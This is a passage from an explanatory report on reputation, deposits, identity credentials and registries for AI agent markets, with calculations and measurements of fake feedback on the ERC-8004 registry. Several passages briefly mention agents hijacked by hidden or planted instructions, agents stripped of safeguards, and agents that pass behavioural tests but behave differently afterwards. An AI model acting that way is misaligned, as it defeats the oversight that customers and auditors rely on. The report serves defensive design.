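Friedman and Resnick preferred a name that each person can obtain only once per market. A trusted intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym. A blind signature lets the intermediary do this without learning which pseudonym it has certified, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Customers then know that the seller can't come back under another certified name, although they don't know who the seller is. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation, even among players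 of very different wealth.

For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to each operator, since one person can run thousands of agents. Its effectiveness would depend on how well the intermediary could tell operators apart, because someone who registered several companies or borrowed other people's documents could collect several names.

### What an old name earned on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured the premium in a real market. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay under a name with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and prepared pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his old name and the other under a new one. He handled questions, packing and shipping the same way for both.

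In 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the old name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The plausible range for this premium runs from about zero to 18%. The old name sold 63% of its lots, and the new ones sold 56%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers. Counted lot by lot, people who had previously left feedback for Swanson made up 24% of the old name's bidders and 11% of the new names'.

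A premium of 8% gives a seller only a moderate reason to stay honest. Suppose a lot sells for $14 under a new name and $15.13 under the old one. A seller who takes a buyer's money and keeps the cards can resell them for $14 under a new name, about as much as the old name's premium on 12 lots. If he cheated every buyer for a week, he would gain about 12 weeks' worth of premium, so the old name is worth keeping only if a new one would take longer than that to catch up. At the end of the 12-week experiment, the new accounts, with up to 17 positive ratings each, had not measurably closed the gap.

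Bad ratings were less effective than the theory assumes. Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings for items that did not match their description, then sold another 35 pairs of lots. The negative ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. This may be partly because the sample was small, and partly because eBay then displayed only the net score beside a listing, so buyers had to click to find the complaints. Another study found that the share of negative ratings began to affect prices after eBay put it on display in 2003.

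### A model of agents that can start again

Gatta and colleagues combine these ideas in a model of an agent that can cheat and then come back. They describe its reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The score F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume v(F, M), the amount of business customers entrust to the agent.

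Volume rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. Gatta and colleagues use the square root of F × M in their calculations. An agent with perfect ratings but a very short record (F = 1, M = 0.04) gets 20% of the maximum volume. One with good ratings and a long record (F = 0.81, M = 1) gets 90%.

In each period the agent works honestly or cheats. Cheating brings in

(θ − κS)v − κR

and honest work brings in

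fv − aκSv − the cost of doing the work well.

The deposit in these formulas is an example of staking and slashing. The agent stakes money in advance, and the market confiscates, or slashes, it after misconduct. The table's example is an agent that buys supplies for small businesses with their money. At its best it handles $10,000 a month, which counts as a volume of 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
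|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Share of the volume that a cheat can take | 0.5 |
| f | Share of the volume that an honest agent earns in fees | 0.05 |
| κR | Fixed cost of returning to business after cheating | 0.05 ($500) |
| κS | Deposit, as a share of the volume | to be worked out |
| a | Cost of tying up each dollar of the deposit for a month | 0.02 |
| v(1,1) | Volume with a perfect score and a full record | 1 ($10,000) |

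Suppose there is no deposit and the agent is still little known, handling $1,000 a month and earning $50 in fees. If it steals half the money, it gains $500 but spends $500 on returning, so it ends up with nothing. With an excellent reputation, it handles $10,000 a month and earns $500 in fees, but stealing half would bring in $4,500 after the cost of returning.

A better reputation therefore increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal. Which of the two grows faster depends on how much the operator values future income, so an excellent record alone does not make an agent safe to trust with a large sum.

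### How large a deposit has to be

Gatta and colleagues begin with a single month. Leaving aside the cost of good work, cheating brings in more than honesty whenever

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR

is above zero. A larger deposit reduces the gain from cheating, but each dollar of it makes a net difference of only 1 − a, because the honest agent pays a to keep that dollar tied up. The temptation is greatest for the agent with the best reputation. Setting the expression to zero at v(1,1) gives the deposit at which even that agent gains nothing extra by cheating:

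κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)] / (1 − a)

For the purchasing agent, this is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05)/0.98, or about 41% of the money it handles, so it has to deposit about $4,080 on $10,000. If it then steals $5,000, it loses the deposit and the $500 cost of returning, which leaves about $420. If it stays honest, it earns $500 in fees and pays about $80 to keep the deposit tied up, which also leaves about $420.

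The calculation assumes that every agent that cheats loses its deposit. If an evaluator could prove only half of all thefts, the expected loss from cheating would be half as large, and the required deposit would rise to 0.40/(0.5 − 0.02), or 83% of the money the agent handles. If only 30% of thefts led to a penalty, the deposit would have to exceed all the money the agent handles. Better detection can therefore matter more than a larger deposit.

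A deposit also needs someone with the authority to confiscate it. Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable bonds as an alternative to entry fees, and observe that a fee needs no central authority to judge behaviour. Even where such an authority exists, someone has to report the misconduct, and a buyer who is satisfied with an unlawful service won't report it.

### When the operator thinks about next year

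The 41% figure leaves out future income. An operator who cheats also gives up the fees that the old reputation would have brought in later, so a smaller deposit may be enough. Gatta and colleagues account for this with a discount factor, β (beta), the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. β is low for an operator who needs money urgently or expects to lose the agent soon. For example, a one-in-five chance of a shutdown each month would bring β down to about 0.8. The operator of a stripped agent may often expect to lose it soon, because a host or payment company could cut it off at any time.

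The agent now compares two totals. If it cheats, it gets the stolen money plus the discounted value of starting again with a poor reputation. If it stays honest, it gets this month's fees plus the discounted value of the reputation it keeps.

When reputations change very slowly, the model has an exact solution. Without a deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ, the share the agent could steal, is greater than f/(1 − β), and less tempting if θ is smaller. This threshold is the present value of earning the fee f forever on each dollar of volume. For the purchasing agent with a β of 0.9, the threshold is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which equals the share it could steal.

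The table shows the solution applied to the purchasing agent. A new identity starts with 1% of the maximum volume, as in the calculations of Gatta and colleagues.

| Value today of $1 earned next month | Without a deposit, the agent cheats if it handles more than | Deposit needed to prevent cheating |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,100 a month | 41% |
| $0.50 | $1,200 a month | 37% |
| $0.80 | $1,900 a month | 22% |
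| $0.90 | It never cheats | None |

The last row is too optimistic for most markets because reputations barely change in this version of the model, so an agent that starts again stays near $100 of business a month permanently. Suppose instead that an agent that cheats earns nothing for a while and then recovers all its business at once. The purchasing agent then stays honest without a deposit only if recovery takes at least about 22 months with a β of 0.9, or about a year with a β of 0.95. Recovery is much faster than that in a market where an operator can buy convincing reviews in an afternoon.

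Gatta and colleagues solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. They assumed that a cheat can take 70% of the volume and an honest agent earns 6%. Larger deposits and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. In one set of runs, with slowly changing reputations and a β of 0.9, they tried deposits of up to 30%, and a large enough deposit made cheating unprofitable at every level of reputation. The one-month formula would have required a deposit of about 61%, so future income replaced at least half of it.

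The calculations also compared cheating that forces the agent to start again under a new identity with cheating that leaves it with its old name and a lower score. Cheating was generally profitable at more levels of reputation when the agent kept its name. Identity resets are usually the problem, but in these runs a single fraud lowered the score by only a fixed fraction and did not shorten the record. If the fraction is a tenth, an agent with a score of 0.9 falls to 0.81 and remains far ahead of any newcomer.

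Permanent names are therefore useful only if the market reacts strongly to serious misconduct. A rating that averages one theft with hundreds of good reviews can leave the thief better off than an honest beginner. An operator that is free to replace a damaged name will use whichever name brings in more business.

The model is theoretical and uses no data from a real market of agents. In it, reputations follow average feedback exactly, so no agent suffers from an unlucky review or benefits from a false one. It therefore overestimates honesty wherever false reviews are easy to produce.

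### What deposits cost honest agents

The purchasing agent with a 41% deposit pays about $80 a month in capital costs, which is 16% of its fees. If its cost of capital doubled to 4% a month, it would need a deposit of about 42% and pay $167 a month, a third of its fees. An honest agent pays this cost for as long as it stays in business, but a cheat stops paying once it cheats.

For very busy agents, a larger deposit can make cheating more attractive. This can happen when the cost of capital a is greater than 1 − β, because the honest agent's future costs can then outweigh the deterrent effect. But in the version with slowly changing reputations, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never makes an otherwise honest agent cheat. The proof assumes that a is smaller than the fee f, so that honest work remains profitable. They leave open what happens if the deposit costs more than the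 agent earns, which might drive honest agents to cheat or leave.

Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that never cheat, a larger deposit never increases the effort an agent puts into its service and can reduce it. Good work attracts more business, but each additional dollar of business is less profitable when the agent has to post a deposit against it. Effort also tends to fall as the score rises, because an agent with excellent ratings has less to gain from improving them. It tends to rise with the length of the record, because customers respond more to a good score backed by more evidence.

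Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on it, or accepting assets that the agent could not easily use elsewhere, since either would lower the cost to honest agents. Raising the cost of returning, κR, would allow a smaller deposit. Legal liability could raise it, because an operator remains liable after changing names.

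A deposit that grows with volume is easier on small operators than a flat entry fee, since a beginner who handles $1,000 posts only about $410. But a beginner may have to borrow that at a high interest rate, while a rich fraudster can post it from spare cash. The deposit still deters the fraudster if he expects to lose it for cheating. An entry fee is a weaker deterrent because he pays it whether or not he cheats and can treat it as a business expense.

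## Agent IDs and certificates

A deposit or a record of past conduct deters cheating only if customers can tell which agent it belongs to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) describes how an agent could carry that information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person and to certify its properties. Both papers are proposals and include no trials with real agents.

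### What an ID contains

An agent ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any facts that could help someone decide whether to deal with the agent. The ID can either include an attribute or link to it. The table shows the 2024 proposal's four kinds of attribute for the data-cleaning agent.

| Kind of attribute | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
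| Behaviour | Past incidents | A client list leaked after a job |
| Properties | Documentation and test results | How often the model invented data in tests |
| Context | Standing instructions and memory | An instruction to fill gaps only from reliable sources |
| Relationships | Agents that it created or that created it | A second agent that it started to look up postcodes |

An agent's standing instructions could reveal that someone has tampered with it, but they may also contain private information about its user. The ID's issuer can therefore show more to an investigator than to a customer.

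Chan and colleagues suggested that a first version include only three attributes: the developer's published description of the system, a database of incidents involving that system, and links to the agent's parents and offspring.

### One ID for each running agent

The ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one interaction history. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number. Every Boeing 747 has its own number, which is linked to that plane's maintenance and incident history. Two agents running on the same model can differ more than two 747s do, because their users may have given them different instructions or an attacker may have hijacked one.

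Both data-cleaning agents in the running example use the same open-weight model. If customers could look up incidents only by model, the honest operator would share the blame for the dishonest one's invented telephone numbers. The incident database in the suggested first version has this weakness because it covers a whole system. Chan and colleagues would add records for single instances once agents run for longer.

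Separate IDs also help investigators follow a chain of agents. In one of the 2024 scenarios, a user's agent creates several others, through different companies, to make scam calls. The telephone service logs each calling agent's ID. Because every ID links back to the original agent, the police can trace all the calls to one user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably also do this through internet addresses, but more slowly.

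Instances don't last, which is a problem for a reputation system. Under the 2024 definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. If each new session started with a clean record, a user could reset an agent's identity just by starting a new session. Links between old and new instances help, but a user can avoid them by copying the contents of one session into another.

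*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2024 proposal. A long-lived agent keeps its ID through restarts, and every copy gets a new ID linked to its parent. However, an operator who copies an agent on a private machine has no reason to record the link. To deter that operator, the incident record has to follow the person or company behind the agent. Chan and colleagues list grouping incidents by user as an option, but they left it out of their suggested first version.

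### One transaction from start to finish

In the 2025 proposal, the agent ID combines the results of identity binding and certification so that a customer's software can read them in one place. Certification covers making, checking and revoking claims about the agent.

Suppose a small firm's purchasing software contacts an agent about cleaning the firm's client list. The agent sends its ID with its offer, and the software has to rule out three kinds of forgery.

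1. Someone may have altered the ID on its way to the customer. An encrypted connection prevents this.
2. Someone may have invented an ID and attributed it to a respected issuer. A missing or invalid digital signature exposes the fake.
3. The agent may be presenting a genuine ID that belongs to another agent. To prevent this, the issuer has to tie the ID cryptographically to the agent's own messages. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about origin to images and other content, as a possible model.

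An ID that passes these checks is authentic, but its contents may still be wrong. The customer has to decide separately whether to trust the issuer.

The software then reads the certificates. An auditor has certified that the agent deletes client data after each job and that a person approves any doubtful correction. The software confirms that the firm trusts this auditor and that both certificates are still valid. The incident record shows one complaint about a late delivery. Finally, a trusted intermediary confirms that it holds the name of the company running the agent, and the firm sends its file.

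Three weeks later, the firm's clients start receiving scam emails that contain a misspelling found only in the cleaned file. The firm reports the incident under the agent's ID. The auditor investigates, finds copies of client lists on an unprotected server, and revokes the deletion certificate. The next customer's software detects that the certificate is no longer valid and selects a different agent. The firm can also ask the intermediary for the operator's name and sue.

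A revocation takes effect only when customers learn of it. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that is connected to three services when its owner discovers that an attacker controls it. The owner can cancel its access centrally, but a service that has stored the earlier permission may keep letting it in. Similarly, a customer who checks an agent's certificate only on Monday but sends it files all week will miss a revocation on Tuesday. Certificates that expire after a day would shorten the delay, but they would have to be renewed daily.

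Chan and colleagues leave open when an auditor should revoke a certificate. They note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as the agent keeps running. An operator could also change the agent's underlying model while the certificate is still valid, which is a separate technical problem.

Anyone affected by an agent can contribute to its incident record, which is one advantage over customer ratings. A customer who wants a stolen client list tidied up will not complain about the agent that does it, but a bank that traces a fraud to that agent could report it. Chan and colleagues see such reports as a way to monitor agents that people run on their own machines, without a company overseeing them. They also warn of floods of false reports, which a rival could use to ruin an honest agent's reputation. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would reduce this risk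 but might deter some genuine witnesses.

### How a refusal to deal creates the incentive

HTTPS is the secure version of the protocol that browsers use to load websites. To use it, a website needs a certificate confirming that it controls its domain name. Browsers warn visitors about sites without a certificate, so those sites lose visitors. No central authority forced websites to switch to HTTPS. Chan and colleagues attribute the switch to awareness of the security benefits and to pressure from browser makers, search engines and other organisations. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, made switching easier by issuing certificates automatically.

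Chan and colleagues expect that software could treat agents the same way. A buyer's assistant could read an agent's ID and refuse an unsafe deal without bothering the buyer. Large companies could avoid agents that have no ID, and governments could require one for large financial transactions.

A service can encourage agents to get IDs without refusing those that lack them. For example, an address database might allow 10,000 lookups an hour to agents with an ID and 100 to everyone else. A data-cleaning agent could then check a file of 5,000 addresses in half an hour with an ID, but would need 50 hours without one. A person looking up a single address would notice no difference.

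A valid credential doesn't prove that its holder is honest. An HTTPS certificate confirms control of a domain name, so a fraudulent shop can hold a valid one for its own domain. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt for people who run their own agents, since services that require IDs could otherwise shut them out or force them to use a company's agents. This would protect honest users of open-weight models, but someone running an agent stripped of its safeguards could get an ID as easily as they could. Customers who want to favour honest agents therefore have to check what each ID contains and refuse agents whose IDs show problems such as a revoked certificate or a serious incident.

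Agents can also avoid the ID check by posing as people or older software. A service that only agents use can require an ID from every visitor, but an ordinary website can't, because people and older software don't have agent IDs. An agent stripped of its ID can fill in the same web form as a person, and the puzzles that websites use to detect machines are unreliable.

Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels" that are faster or easier for agents to use than pages designed for people. This would give agents a practical reason to use channels where the service can ask for an ID. They warned in 2025 that this advantage might not last, because agents could soon learn to handle ordinary websites well.

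### Adoption, behaviour and privacy

An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. At first, an operator would pay for certificates that few customers ask for, and a customer who refused agents without them would lose most of the available suppliers. Companies running rival systems may also deliberately reject each other's IDs. Chan and colleagues give the example of a developer that limits access to its reputation system to promote its own agents, much as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. An honest agent could then lose its good record by changing marketplaces.

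Wide adoption of a poorly designed system is dangerous. The internet's routing system, the Border Gateway Protocol, lets any network claim without proof that it has a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version has spread slowly because everyone already depends on the old one.

The second limit is what an auditor can honestly certify. An auditor can check which tools an agent can use or whether a person reviews its work, but showing that the agent will never break a safety rule is much harder. Chan and colleagues say that certificates should cover only what is feasible to know, because otherwise they create false confidence. For the data-cleaning agent, an auditor could certify the procedure for deleting files with more confidence than a promise never to invent a telephone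 number or accept a stolen list. The certificates would therefore cover some of the skipped safeguards that contribute to the edge, but not most of the deception or the unlawful jobs.

Closer monitoring would reveal more about an agent. In one of the 2024 scenarios, a trusted third party reads an agent's whole interaction history while the agent runs, checks that nobody has hijacked it with hidden instructions, and adds a certificate to its ID. This would also let the third party see everything the customer had sent. Chan and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as an alternative, but an agent can pass a test and behave differently afterwards.

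Privacy is the third limit. The times and details of an agent's activity may reveal who its user is, even though the identifier doesn't name anyone. Companies could track a long-lived ID across sites, as they track people with cookies. If the records leaked, attackers could pick out valuable agents and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit most. Governments could force companies to reveal the people behind particular IDs. Chan and colleagues add that services might rank users by the information in their IDs and unfairly exclude some of them.

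These risks grow as the incentive gets stronger. A record that follows an operator everywhere is the hardest to escape by changing names, but it also reveals the most about the operator. If most of the market refuses to deal with agents without IDs, people who object to being tracked will have little choice but to accept it.

### Showing that a person exists without naming them

One reply to the privacy objection is that a credential doesn't have to reveal a name. Chan and colleagues note that identity binding could disclose only that a real person is responsible for an agent. They cite *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

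A personhood credential proves that its holder is human and reveals nothing else. A government could offer one to everybody with a tax number. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person only one credential. They also require that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

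According to Adler and colleagues, the scheme's security depends on AI systems' inability to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer could therefore require applicants to appear in person or bring a physical document.

Suppose an online marketplace allows one data-cleaning business per credential. An operator who cheats and loses the account can't open another with the same credential, even though the marketplace never learns who the operator is. An operator who wants forty fake customers to post reviews needs credentials from forty people. The proposal makes identity resets and Sybil attacks harder, and it closely resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-per-market pseudonym. Ordinary websites could also benefit by slowing down any visitor with neither a personhood credential nor an agent ID.

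However, the privacy protection limits the penalty to the loss of one marketplace. Because nobody can connect an operator's pseudonyms, a marketplace that expels a cheat can't warn the others, and the cheat can start again in the next with a clean record. Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, to avoid giving one organisation too much power, so a person might obtain more than one credential. A dishonest operator could also pay other people for their credentials.

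A personhood credential doesn't make its holder legally answerable either. Even the issuer can't trace the pseudonym to a person, so the victim of a leak can't use it to sue the operator, and the police can't use it to find an operator who works for fraudsters. An intermediary that holds the operator's name and releases it for a legal claim would solve this, but operators would have to trust it to keep the name secret until then.

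Nor does the credential reveal anything about the agent. The operator of a stripped agent is a person and would qualify for one.

### What standards bodies had taken up by late 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, began work on agent identity in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a project to show how companies could identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to a person. They were still asking basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should change with each task, and how to revoke an agent's keys.

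The plan covered agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues excluded external agents from untrusted sources in the first stage, so it did not cover a small business dealing with an unknown data-cleaning agent. They left room for public-facing agents later.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received about 650 responses and has since widened its scope to include consumer uses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of work.

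On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledged that existing standards don't fully meet the principles. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration as a planned project.

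The principles adopt much of what Chan and colleagues proposed for identity binding and revocation. As Biometric Update summarises them, they don't include a shared incident record or certificates of good behaviour, the parts of the proposal that would let customers choose a trustworthy agent over a merely identifiable one.

Other standards cover further pieces. The table draws on the survey by Otsuka and colleagues, published in April 2026.

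| Part of the proposal | Related standard or draft | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier for one running agent | SPIFFE, which lets systems issue short-lived credentials to running software | It identifies the software without showing what it will do |
| A link to a responsible person | AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force | The authors had yet to write its section on security |
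| A description of the agent | Agent Cards in Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents | Operators describe their own agents, and no third party checks the claims |
| Certificates that work across services | Verifiable credentials from the World Wide Web Consortium | They can't show whether someone has manipulated the agent's reasoning |

Company practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, a service that receives a bad request can't tell which agent sent it, so it has to block all of them or none.

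## An open registry in use: ERC-8004

A public registry for agents was already running when NIST began its work on agent identity. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents and their ratings on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a database that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can edit or delete its entries. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004*, and the registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that operators had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

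The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a description of it. The reputation registry stores feedback. The validation registry is for the results of independent checks, and it has so far run only on test networks.

### One agent from registration to feedback

Suppose the operator of the honest data-cleaning agent wants customers from outside its usual marketplace. The operator needs a wallet, which is a blockchain account controlled by a secret key, and a little currency to pay transaction fees. The operator registers the agent from this wallet, and the identity registry, without any review, issues the wallet a token with the next free number, say 41,207.

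The operator then publishes a registration file and records the file's address in the registry. The file gives the agent's name, describes its services and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. The operator writes all of this itself. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, the registry can show that a file belongs to an agent, but it can't guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

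A small firm's purchasing software finds the agent in the registry, reads the agent's file and looks up its ratings. The firm sends its client list, pays, and gets the cleaned list back. The registry plays no part in the job or the payment.

Afterwards the firm can post feedback from its own wallet. A feedback record contains a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a longer document, which may include proof of payment. The firm posts 95 with the label "quality". It can withdraw the rating later, but the record stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, so the operator could answer a complaint by showing that it gave a refund. The registry rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and wallets the owner has authorised to manage the agent.

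### Why anyone can register and sell an identity

The designers left registration open so that agents from different organisations could find and assess each other without an intermediary that could turn some of them away. An open record also addresses a problem that Chan and colleagues raised, that a marketplace might keep an agent's reputation to itself. Any marketplace can read the ratings of agent 41,207, and the agent keeps them when it leaves one. But open registration also lets the operator of a stripped agent register as easily as anyone else.

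The identity is the same kind of token that people use to trade digital art, so its owner can transfer it. De Rossi and colleagues mentioned token ownership only as a possible future direction in the first draft, but the designers adopted it before launch. Transfers have honest uses, such as when a business changes hands or a platform registers agents in bulk and passes the identities to its users. One platform, Nookplot, passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities its account had received.

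However, feedback attaches to the agent's number, not its owner, so anyone who buys the identity also gets its ratings. If the honest operator retires and sells number 41,207 with its 300 good reviews, the operator of the stripped agent can buy it and start work under that record the same day.

Each transfer is public, so a careful customer could ignore every rating given before the latest transfer. The registry also clears the agent's payment address when the token moves. Neither measure helps if the seller hands over the wallet's secret key instead of transferring the token, because that changes nothing on the blockchain.

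A seller who can sell a good name on leaving does have a reason to stay honest until the end, unlike the simulated sellers of Lei and colleagues, who planned to cheat in their final rounds. But the highest bidder for the name may be someone who plans to use its reputation to cheat buyers.

### Registered agents and working agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured how people used the registry on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base). The researchers collected every registration and feedback record from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the files those records linked to, the transaction fees and the related payments. By then the three chains had 173,473 registered agents.

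Only 3% of these agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service, and a listed service doesn't necessarily work. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and on Base 37% had none. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but operators had copied the contents. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain.

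Bulk registration explains part of this. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. Platforms such as Nookplot have good reasons to reserve numbers for later use, and doing so isn't fraud. Still, a customer learns almost nothing about an agent from its registration, and an operator who expects to abandon one identity can keep a stock of blank ones ready.

### How far one rating can move a score

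The live registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and reviewers choose their own labels. The same field therefore holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and dollars of revenue. Sorting by label doesn't fully solve the problem, because on Ethereum some reviewers used the label "review" for a five-point scale and others for a 100-point scale. A perfect 5 can therefore lower an agent's average.

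The registry's own summary is a plain average, which anyone can move with one extreme number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single extra rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. An agent with 10 ratings averaging 60 needs one rating of 390 to reach 90. The same method works downwards. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its score to zero.

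Software that ignores ratings outside the range from 0 to 100 blocks this trick, but an operator can still post many perfect scores. Getting from m to t then takes

k = n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. For the agent with 10 ratings averaging 60, that is 30 ratings. Most real agents need far fewer, because they have few ratings to outweigh. On each chain the median agent needed just one perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. These figures cover labels that reviewers appeared to use for scores out of 100.

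Each rating costs only a transaction fee. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base, so the 30 perfect ratings would cost about 8 cents on Base.

The researchers compared this cost with what agents earn. Among Base agents with traceable payments, the median total received was 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of one rating. A fake reputation cost almost nothing, but these agents had so little business that it would not yet have earned most of them much.

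The designers never meant customers to rely on the plain average. In the live version, software requesting a summary must list the reviewers to count. Ethereum's later draft warned that unfiltered ratings were open to Sybil attacks and said other services were expected to work out which reviewers deserved trust. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, those services had yet to emerge, so customers had little basis for choosing which reviewers to count.

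### Reviewers who share a funder

A new wallet can't post a rating until someone sends it currency for the fee. The researchers used this to look for reviewers under common control. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then traced that wallet's first funder, and so on. When several reviewers traced back to the same source, the researchers flagged them as a possible coordinated group. They also linked groups on different chains when the same wallet had funded reviewers in each. They then removed all feedback from flagged reviewers and counted the agents with no feedback left.

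| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

It is hard to find an innocent explanation for some of these groups. On BNB Smart Chain, one address funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. Nearly three-quarters of those records had a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions.

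But a shared funder does not prove shared control. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. A platform might also fund wallets for its genuine users. The researchers excluded funding that came through smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, but they don't report a similar step for exchanges or a test of the method on wallets whose owners were known. Tracing money back through several wallets increases the risk of false links, since a longer chain can connect more unrelated people.

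On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote about three feedback records each on average, while unflagged reviewers wrote about eleven. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviewers wrote more than 600 each. The Ethereum flags call for more caution because the activity behind them looks less like mass-produced reviews. The low figure doesn't rule out fraud, though, since a fraudster could use many wallets once or twice each.

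The method can also miss real groups, for example if an operator funds each false reviewer from a different exchange account. The 80 wallets on Base got their first money through a smart contract, so the main test would have missed them. The researchers found these wallets by tracing the contract's transactions to their sender.

Other evidence against the ratings doesn't depend on who funded whom. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, so a customer could not have found their services through the registry. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of feedback included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a payment system for agents. Some of the others may have paid in another way or tried a free service, but most probably didn't.

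Individual records are just as uninformative. On 6 February 2026, someone gave agent 9382 a score of 100 for "privacy", with a comment praising audited implementations of ERC-8004 (Quicknode, *Feedback #1*, 2026). Less than four minutes later the agent received another 100, and the comment Quicknode displays with it praised the standard's governance features. Neither comment mentions any work the agent did.

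For agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged records. The flagged records had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The Ethereum pattern looks more like an attempt to mislead customers, because it was strongest among agents that listed a service. In that group, 81% of rated agents had flagged feedback, and it raised their scores by a median of 16 points where a comparison was possible.

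### Tying ratings to payments

The researchers recommend requiring every rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Proof of payment is currently optional, and the registry doesn't check it, so someone could copy the details of a stranger's payment from the blockchain and present the payment as their own.

An escrow service can supply better evidence because it handles the money. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which runs on Base, the customer opens a job and deposits the payment in a shared account. The agent does the work, and an evaluator may check it. If the job succeeds, the escrow pays the agent, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If the job fails or the deadline passes, the customer gets the money back.

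This protects a customer against an agent that takes the money and delivers nothing. It protects less well against hidden defects, such as invented telephone numbers, because the evaluator would have to notice them before the money is paid out.

Tying reviews to payments doesn't stop false reviews, but it makes them more expensive. An operator who hires its own agent through another wallet loses only the fees. If the fees were 5% and reviews counted in proportion to the money paid, false reviews backed by $1,000 in payments would cost $50, whereas 19 ordinary ratings on Base cost 5 cents.

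The data may already include such self-dealing. On Base, 669 feedback records cited a specific x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into this escrow. Yet 92.6% of all Base records that claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, so at least 600 flagged records must cite a real payment. The figures don't show whether operators were paying themselves or the method flagged genuine customers whose wallets a platform had funded.

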